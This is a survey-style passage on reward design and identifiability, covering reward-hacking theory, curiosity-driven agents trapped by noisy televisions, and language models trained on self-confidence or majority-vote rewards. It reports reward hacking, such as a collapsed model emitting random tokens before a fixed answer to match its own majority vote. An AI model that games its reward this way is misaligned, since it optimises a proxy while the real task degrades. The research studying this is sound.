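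$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

These mixtures of size and brightness are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A second graphics program could take $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ as its settings, compute size and brightness from them, and draw the same pictures as often as the first program does. A network that outputs size and brightness separately has recovered the first program's settings but mixed together the second's. The network could not determine which program made the pictures, however many it was given.

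Locatello and colleagues leave open whether the task can be done in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But they argue that the method must build in a correct assumption about that structure.

They also tested existing methods without labels, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. They knew the factors behind the images but used them only to grade the results. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in the grades. Method and settings together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed, which is essentially luck. A user would therefore want to train many models and keep a good one, but the scores that needed no labels, such as how accurately a model could reconstruct its images, did not reliably identify the good ones. Settings that had worked on one set of images did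 at least as well as a random choice on another set only 59 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent if the grading measure also changed. The translation program had much the same problem, because its own marks could not establish whether its Polish had improved.

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019), 100 labelled images, between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of each data set, were enough to pick out good models. Selection still worked when each label had a 10 per cent chance of being random, or when labels took only five values. It worked somewhat less well when labels covered only two of the factors. Using the same labels during training gave even better results. The impossibility theorem no longer applies, because the method now has some information about the true factors. Nearly all the information still comes from the unlabelled images,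 and the labels indicate which of the equally good descriptions people want.

An assumption can serve the same purpose. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish learning the same description on every run from learning the true one, since agreement between runs doesn't guarantee truth. To show that a method learns the true description, they assume roughly that the process that generates the data doesn't stretch or squash distances between factors too much. This condition is hard to check directly. Still, with a standard network followed by a simple statistical step, they matched some of the best existing methods on artificial benchmarks, and they separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches in microscope images of cells. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) obtains similar guarantees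 from a different assumption, about the mechanisms by which the factors produce the data.

### Proxy rewards, where the designers know the right answer

Designers who do know what they want may still train on something simpler. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is safe. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

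$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, so a change that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal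 rewards are hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth less.

These conclusions hold for a robot that either always or never cleans a given room, which leaves it only eight policies. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40 per cent of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

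Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if a change of policy that raises one never lowers the other. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), this holds only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful, unhackable proxy must therefore rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

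The theorem is so strong because the expected total is linear,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function is then like a slope that rises in a fixed direction. Suppose that the true reward rises towards the north and the proxy towards the north-north-west. A step just north of east goes up by the first and down by the second, and a step the opposite way does the reverse. With enough freedom to adjust its policy, an agent can always take such a step unless the two directions are the same. Considering only good policies doesn't help. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, because that set leaves room for small steps in every direction.

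An agent with a finite list of policies can't change its policy by arbitrarily small amounts, and for such lists Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists that isn't equivalent to the true reward. They construct it by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently have equal value, just before their order would reverse. The proxy then treats some unequal policies as equal but doesn't reverse the order of any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. It also proves a similar impossibility for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, where even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a safe alternative. For rewards, the guarantee has limited practical use because the construction starts from the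 true reward, which the designers hoped to do without.

A proxy can be hackable without being hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and bases its own on proxies that correlate with the true reward. This seems a fair criticism of the definition as a description of reward hacking. But a correlation is not guaranteed to hold outside the range of behaviour over which it was measured, and training can move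 a policy outside that range.

### Whether a system will find the concept people meant

Labels and proxies would matter less if a capable system studying the world on its own arrived at the same concepts as people, because designers could then point to the right concept instead of defining it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued against relying on this in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an early essay on Arbital.

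Christiano's example is a system that learns to recognise which scenes contain humans. If its developers train it to reproduce human labels, a better system will predict those labels more accurately, including the labeller's mistakes. Until researchers knew more about learning without labels, Christiano recommended not assuming that it would produce a system that identifies which scenes "really" contain humans, even where a person would be fooled. That assumption depends on vague ideas about the system's internal concepts, whereas it is fairly clear what training on labels will produce. The problem is worse for concepts like "good", where it is harder to say what the correct answer would be.

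He presented this as advice about research, not as a forecast. He called it "a very reasonable hypothesis" that progress in unsupervised learning would let machines understand instructions in ordinary language, but he wasn't persuaded that it was much more likely than not. Chatbots now follow such instructions, but their developers also train them on human feedback, so this success doesn't show that learning from unlabelled text would have been enough.

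*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes the opposing hope by giving conditions under which a concept in one system must have a translation in another. In the exact case, two parts of the world share such a concept if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Not every set of variables has such a quantity, and the interesting cases usually meet these conditions only approximately.

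Experimental evidence is mixed on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that neural networks' internal representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. After correcting for this, models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replied that the correction itself can remove that convergence.

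Similarity could also come from how people build the models. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612. The comparison used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But two models can clearly resemble each other without having learned the same thing about the world.

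Even if models converge with one another, they may not share people's concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that human-like concepts emerge in models that learn to predict text. However, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a mismatch between people and vision models on a test that asks which of three pictures is the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. The mismatch appeared in many kinds of model, including unsupervised ones.

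In one study, researchers used human judgements about a few thousand images to adjust one model, had that model make similar judgements about a million images, and trained other models on the results. Agreement with people rose substantially, and the models also became better at learning new categories from a single picture. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) used data from human brains instead, and raised agreement on a similar test from 43.7 to 49.9 per cent, where guessing would give 33.3. Unlabelled data seem to bring models partway to human concepts, and a small amount of information from people brings them closer.

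### Where the choice comes from

In all these cases, several objectives fit the data or the proxy equally well, so choosing among them requires something else. This can be an assumption, such as a limit on how far apart two members of a group may be; labels, such as a hundred descriptions of images; or a preference, such as the owner's view of how much a clean kitchen is worth. A system that sets its own reward can generate any number of further scores, but scores that depend only on what it already has can't settle the choice for people.

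The theorems cover every possible set of distances, every process that could have generated the data and every policy, while a designer needs a method that works on the cases that actually arise. They therefore don't show that the selection has to be difficult or exact. A hundred careless labels were enough for the image models, and an unverified assumption was enough to sort out the cell images. In both cases, the researchers knew this only because they could check independently.

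## Experiments with simulated agents that reward their own exploration

Video games are useful for studying agents that reward themselves because games have scores. Researchers can hide the score from an agent during training and use it afterwards to check whether the agent has learned to play.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did this with 48 Atari games and six other simulated environments. The agent's only reward was curiosity, the error in its own predictions. One network, $\phi$, condenses each screen $x$ into a short list of numbers. A second network, $f$, predicts the next list from the current screen and the agent's action $a$. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and what follows:

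$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

Burda and colleagues also hid from the agents the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals much about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive will get a high score. The curious agents learned to avoid dying even without the signal, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

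With one choice of $\phi$, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In a larger training run, the agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. But in some games the curious agent did worse than the random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity usually works because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty also tends to score points. If so, the designers had already built part of the success criterion into the games, and the results are partly evidence about the games' design.

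### The noisy television

Some things stay unpredictable however long an agent studies them. Suppose an agent's reward is its surprise, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what it then saw. If a television switches at random among eight channels, even a perfect predictor gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so the agent receives 3 bits of reward at every switch. It receives no reward in a corridor it has fully learned.

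Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed this problem in their games, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent earned an external reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from its start. The agent never reached that room without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to get there every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, the agent learned drastically more slowly, although in long runs it sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

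The same problem soon appeared in a real game. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no exploration bonus averaged 2,497.

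*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, which fits the definition used here. Prediction error is a proxy for learning something new, and the television raises that error without teaching the agent anything.

### Remedies for the noisy television

In the second of these papers, Burda and colleagues introduced *random network distillation*, which gives the agent a different prediction task. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and another network learns to reproduce that list. The correct list depends only on the current screen, so chance plays no part in it, and the error is high only for screens unlike those the agent has already seen. With this error added as a bonus to the game's own rewards, the agent averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

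Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, this bonus often led it to keep jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience. The bonus also didn't lead to long-range planning. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the agent only rarely happened to do this.

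Random channels can still distract an agent if there are enough of them. *BAMDP Shaping* points out that an agent may ignore a screen that flips among a few preset images but stay forever in front of one that never runs out of new images.

An older remedy rewards the agent for improving its predictions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both this remedy and the prediction-error reward to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards on a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares show a new random pattern at every visit, and the other half are predictable. After 35,000 steps, the agent with the raw prediction-error reward had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half. The lowest achievable error on the random half is 7.07, so this agent predicted the learnable squares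 about as badly as if they had been noise. The agent rewarded for improvement had an average error of 2.94 on the predictable half.

The difficulty is measuring improvement cheaply. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train an extra network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest update. If $\varepsilon^{(\tau)}$ is the logarithm of the prediction error after update $\tau$, the reward is

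$$r_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_t^{(\tau-1)}\big] - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}.$$

For static on a screen, the two terms are equal on average and the reward is about zero. When the agent sees something it can learn, the reward is positive at first and fades as the agent learns it.

One experiment tested seven methods on a simulated car in a valley. It divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and showed random readings. The results for four of the seven methods, averaged over five runs, follow.

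| What the agent earns reward for | Cells visited without noise | Rank | Cells visited with noise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91% | 1 | 61% | 2 |
| Errors about things it can control | 91% | 2 | 13% | 7 |
| Improvement in its predictions | 77% | 5 | 67% | 1 |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 6 | 28% | 5 |

The 6-point lead for rewarding improvement is small compared with the variation between runs, but the fall from second place to last is not. The test's designer chooses how much noise to include, and that choice strongly affects which method looks best.

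### Rewarding behaviour that can be told apart

*Skill discovery* rewards an agent for developing several distinct ways of behaving. The agent receives a random label $z$ and acts, and a classifier tries to work out the label from the states the agent visits. The easier this is, the higher the reward. Formally, training maximises the mutual information between states and labels,

$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \rho(s \mid z) - \log \rho(s)\big],$$

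where $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the share of time that skill $z$ spends in state $s$, and $\rho(s)$ is the average over all skills. If a simulated dog has two equally likely skills, one that keeps it in the kitchen and one that keeps it in the garden, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the dog lies on its left side under one label and on its right side under the other. The formula doesn't favour the pair of skills that an owner would find more useful.

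Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The achievable distributions form a solid with flat faces and corners, and for any reward that depends only on the state, some policy at a corner is optimal. Skill discovery learns policies at these corners, so every skill it learns is optimal for some reward.

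However, it misses most of the other corners. The skills that training keeps must all be equally far from their average, which under a regularity condition allows at most as many distinct skills as there are states. The number of corners can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 4 actions and 10 states, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but no more than 10 distinct skills. Allowing more labels only produces duplicate skills. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that simply picking the best learned skill will give poor results for many rewards.

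Their positive result concerns the average of the skills. Suppose that people later supply a reward, and that the agent moves from a starting distribution $\rho$ to a new one, $\rho^*$, at a cost of

$$\text{regret}(\rho^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho).$$

Regret is the reward that the agent still misses out on, and the second term measures how far it had to move from its starting point. Starting from the average of the skills keeps the sum of the two lowest for the worst-case reward. The theorem makes precise the idea of preparing for an unknown task, but it assumes that the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state. Eysenbach and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat unrealistic". A real agent can only adjust the weights of its network and observe the result.

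### Agents that set their own goals

Autotelic agents need a way to tell whether they have reached a goal. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary training with several goals, engineers write both parts. An autotelic agent generates goals itself and computes the reward internally. In the simplest case, this *goal-conditioned* reward is

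$$R(s, a, g) \in \{0, 1\},$$

which is 1 if taking action $a$ in state $s$ achieves goal $g$, and 0 otherwise.

People may still decide what can count as a goal. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put agents in a simulated kitchen, which the agents perceive and act on through text. A goal is a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when the phrase appears word for word in the room's description. After each attempt, a program called the social peer lists the goals the agent reached, whether or not it was aiming for them, and the agent can then choose these goals for itself. The researchers gave the peer a list of 14 goals that lead up to freezing and boiling water.

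An agent that chose at random among the goals it had discovered scored 72 out of 100 on this list. One that preferred goals it achieved about half the time, and explored further after each attempt, scored 87. In another version, the peer reported every goal the agent reached, including many arrangements of containers inside other containers. This agent discovered around 50,000 goals and scored 0, though the researchers stopped it after half as many steps as the others. The few goals that involved water were such a small share of the total that it hardly ever practised them.

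The third agent discovered far more goals than the other two, which could discover at most 14, but it ranked last on the researchers' list. A further agent received its goals from the researchers, who mixed the 14 real goals with 100 impossible ones that named made-up substances, and it still scored 68. In this kitchen, who decided which results were worth reporting seems to have mattered more than who picked the goals.

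### Deciding which agent did better

One way to avoid a fixed list is to ask whether an agent keeps producing something new. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that an observer, either a person or an algorithm, considers new. This definition is easy to satisfy, because a lenient observer would count an agent that counts to ever larger numbers as open-ended. A stricter observer could require things that are "interestingly new", but the paper gives no test for interestingness and leaves the judgement to the observer. The definition also does not require the agent to get better at anything.

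Even counting the states an agent visits requires someone to decide which states count as different. For the car in the valley, Hou and colleagues divided the possible states into 100 cells. Coverage can also increase while other measures do not. When Burda and colleagues let the curiosity reward carry over from one game of *Montezuma's Revenge* to the next, instead of stopping when the agent died, agents found more rooms but their average score stayed about the same.

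Most comparisons therefore use *held-out tasks*, which the agent doesn't see until it has finished exploring. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, turned this into a standard test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Agents first train without any external reward, then adapt to twelve movement tasks with rewards written by people. In 2021, none of eight leading methods solved it. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported a near-optimal score for an agent that saw only images. Held-out tasks allow comparisons between agents that have learned quite different things, but people choose the tasks.

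*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It proposes that the purpose of exploration is to build a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, which the agent can later use to plan for new tasks. The researchers tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same learning system. Some rewarded curiosity, some rewarded visits to rarely seen states, and others rewarded control over outcomes, as skill discovery does.

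Curiosity did best overall, but no single reward was best everywhere. On 25 movement tasks, many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task's own reward, before any practice on the task itself. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the best method reached 51 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the game's own reward. *Never Give Up*, which rewards novelty both within the current game and over the agent's whole life, helped later learning in Craftax the most. After 500,000 steps of practice with the game's own reward, the agent that had explored this way scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

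Which method did best also depended on what Keller and colleagues measured. In one experiment, a simulated walker explored freely and then had to learn to run. A form of prediction-error curiosity needed the least practice to reach a given score, but random network distillation led to the highest score after a fixed 200,000 steps. Someone who pays for every hour of a robot's practice might prefer the first, while someone with a fixed amount of practice would choose the second. In Craftax, ten times as much rehearsal inside the world model made agents better on their first try at the task but worse at learning from later practice. The data don't determine which of these matters more.

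### From simulated worlds to deployed systems

Simulation lets researchers establish causes. Burda and colleagues could run the same maze with and without a television, so they knew what had slowed their agents down. Researchers can also repeat a run with different random seeds and know exactly which parts of a world are predictable. These experiments are therefore good evidence that an intrinsic reward can rise, or stay high, while an agent learns nothing useful.

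These experiments are weaker evidence about how often agents would get trapped elsewhere. A noisy screen in a maze is a deliberate trap, and nobody knows how many such traps a factory or a street contains. The successes may not carry over either. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* notes that the benchmark's training and test environments are almost identical. Its method also coped with some disturbances in a second benchmark, but the paper still calls for extra precautions before anyone uses such systems in the real world. Keller and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether exploration in simulation helps real robots.

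Mistakes also do little harm in a game. An agent that keeps jumping over a skull loses a life and starts again, while a physical robot that seeks out rare and dangerous situations could break itself or hurt someone. Even a simple simulator can behave in ways its users didn't plan for. When Burda and colleagues had two curious agents play each other at the tennis game Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator stopped responding and cycled through background colours at random.

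## Experiments with language models rewarded for confidence or agreement

Mathematics problems have known answers, which makes them as useful for studying language models as games are for studying simulated agents. Since 2025, many groups have used these problems to test rewards that a language model computes from its own outputs.

These rewards belong to two families. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. *Confidence* rewards are high when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. One version, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, is

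$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. The reward is therefore highest when the model has no doubt about any token. *Self-certainty*, a close relative, measures how far the probabilities are from giving every token the same chance.

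*Agreement* rewards compare several attempts at the same problem. In the most common version, majority vote, the model solves the problem $N$ times and each attempt earns

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common of the } N, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a model works out 17 × 24 eight times and gets 408 five times, 398 twice and 418 once, the five attempts that ended in 408 receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. In this literature, the "majority" answer is the most common one, even if far fewer than half the attempts produced it.

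### The early gains

The first results were impressive. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority vote to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, on three sets of problems. With two of the sets, the model did as well on new competition problems as a copy trained on the correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75 per cent of the copy's final performance. Whichever set it trained on, its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

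TTRL, another method from 2025, applies majority voting to the test problems themselves, without using their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of the same model's majority answers on a standard test from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent.

Later comparisons confirm these gains but show that they are uneven. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

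| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote produced 83 per cent as much gain as training on correct answers. For the Llama model, the two confidence rewards made almost no difference. The scores somewhat overstate how well the intrinsic rewards worked because, where a run later deteriorated, Ye and colleagues report its best point, which they found using a separate set of problems.

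Some of the improvement may also have little to do with the reward. He et al. cite research that attributes early gains to learning the correct answer format, and Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, notes that even random rewards help some models.

### What the sharpening theorem predicts

He and colleagues explain the gains and the risks by *sharpening*, which makes a model more certain of the answers it already favours, right or wrong. They start from a standard training objective,

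$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this regularisation. If the reward stays fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under majority vote, the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest. A full update, one that goes all the way to the best policy, therefore changes the probability $p$ of the most common answer to a new value $p'$ with

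$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When $\beta = 1$, each full update multiplies the odds of that answer by $e$, or about 2.72. An answer with a probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. Three full updates raise the odds to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, or probabilities of 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, a correct answer that started with a probability of 0.35 falls to 0.04.

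The probability keeps rising because the derivation resets the reference to the latest policy before each update. With a fixed reference, it would stop at 0.64. In practice, fixing the reference would offer little protection. He and colleagues used no penalty by default, and when they did add one, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, at which a single full update would multiply the odds by $e^{200}$.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated that majority-vote training drives the probability of the favoured answer to 1. The theorem of He and colleagues adds a rate and two assumptions:

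- The most common answer stays the same throughout training.
- Its probability rises at every update.

It concludes that the probability converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each update.

These two assumptions do not guarantee that the probability converges to 1 when each update is only partial, as in real training, which takes one small step per round. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each rise half the size of the last, satisfies both assumptions but never passes 0.60. The proof in the paper's appendix relies on the stronger condition that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full-update target. Under that condition the probability does converge to 1, but more slowly than stated in the theorem. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the first raises the answer's probability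 from 0.40 to only 0.42, and it takes eleven updates to pass the 0.64 that one full update would reach.

He and colleagues found that the probability of the most common answer didn't stall when they trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. On each problem, the same answer stayed the most common throughout. It began with between 7 and 15 per cent of the votes, gained votes at each of the first ten steps and had at least 98.5 per cent by step 50. The most common answer is less certain to stay the same in ordinary runs with eight attempts per vote, because an answer with a probability of 0.40 can easily lose to one with 0.35.

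For most confidence rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar proof. Self-certainty needs a separate argument because it doesn't always give more likely outputs a higher reward.

The theorem explains the early gains better than a later decline. Majority answers are usually more accurate than single attempts, so a model that learns to always give its majority answer should become as accurate as its majority vote and stay there. If it then gets worse, the cause is probably something beyond the sharpening of its answers to each separate problem.

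### Rise and fall

In an experiment by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on the DAPO dataset with a reward for matching the majority vote among its own answers. Its scores on problems from three mathematics competitions at first matched or beat those of a copy trained on correct answers, then fell while its reward kept rising. *Collapse* is the stage of training when true performance falls while the proxy reward holds or rises.

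He et al. varied four settings, including how randomly the model samples its answers and how many attempts are counted in each vote. Nearly every run eventually deteriorated. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. More votes led to earlier collapse. With 32 attempts per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, with 16 within 220, and with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass. A larger vote identifies the most common answer more reliably, but it also pushes the model towards that answer more strongly.

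Five intrinsic rewards failed in three different ways:

- *Gradual decline.* Majority vote and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- *Short answers.* One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while two give 0.81. The model learned to write very little.
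- *Repetition.* Two entropy-based rewards averaged the model's confidence over all its tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model could raise the average by padding its answers with it.

Other researchers found self-certainty less robust in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), where rewarding it led to collapse in every setting under prolonged training. Majority vote helped only models that specialised in mathematics. A general model trained on science questions improved for a while under majority vote but collapsed after 500 steps.

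To find out whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with one of the entropy-based rewards. In 22 cases, the model became more certain, but training didn't change whether its preferred answer was correct. In the other three, the preferred answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the two cases that improved, the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct even while the model's preferred answer was wrong.

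Training on one problem could still change the model's answer to another. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tracked the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on. Both answers went from wrong to right. A reward that reinforces a mistake on one problem can therefore improve the model on others. The theorem cannot explain this because it covers only a single problem.

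### Why a small set of problems is safer

The number of training problems strongly affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, training never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

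A harsher test used 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes during training matched a correct answer, yet the model still improved on two competitions outside the training set. The researchers attribute this to the small size of the set, which they say lets the model memorise its answers through limited changes, without altering how it reasons in general. By one measure of distance, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its original behaviour as the one trained on 32.

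Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition. They noticed that once the model always gave the same answer to a problem, every attempt earned the same reward, so training had nothing left to reinforce. With thousands of problems, the model keeps meeting new ones on which its attempts disagree, so training keeps pushing it toward agreement.

After the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues collapsed on DAPO, it responded to every question with an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. They point out that this is an optimal policy for the reward they used, since a model that always answers "12" always matches the majority vote among its own answers.

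It is therefore reasonable to use intrinsic rewards on very small sets, for example to adapt a model to a particular test, but this is little help in replacing human labels at scale.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues measured when collapse occurs using the *Model Collapse Step*, the step of majority-vote training at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match those based on correct answers. Across seven models, it ranged from step 14 to step 195. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. Measuring all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, while ordinary training for all of them would have taken 6.66 billion.

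The measure indicates which models self-training is likely to damage soonest. It is poorly suited to detecting collapse during a run, because the model has already collapsed by the time 99 per cent of the rewards are wrong. Applying the measure as defined also requires an answer key, because it compares every reward with the correct one, although He and colleagues say that it requires no correct answers.

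Some signs of collapse can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Ye and colleagues counted the different final answers in each batch of problems and found that the number fell rapidly as performance collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues found that the reward and the model's distance from its original behaviour jumped suddenly when its accuracy began to fall. A high reward alone is not a reliable sign, because the reward also rose quickly to its maximum in the runs on 32 problems, which did not collapse.

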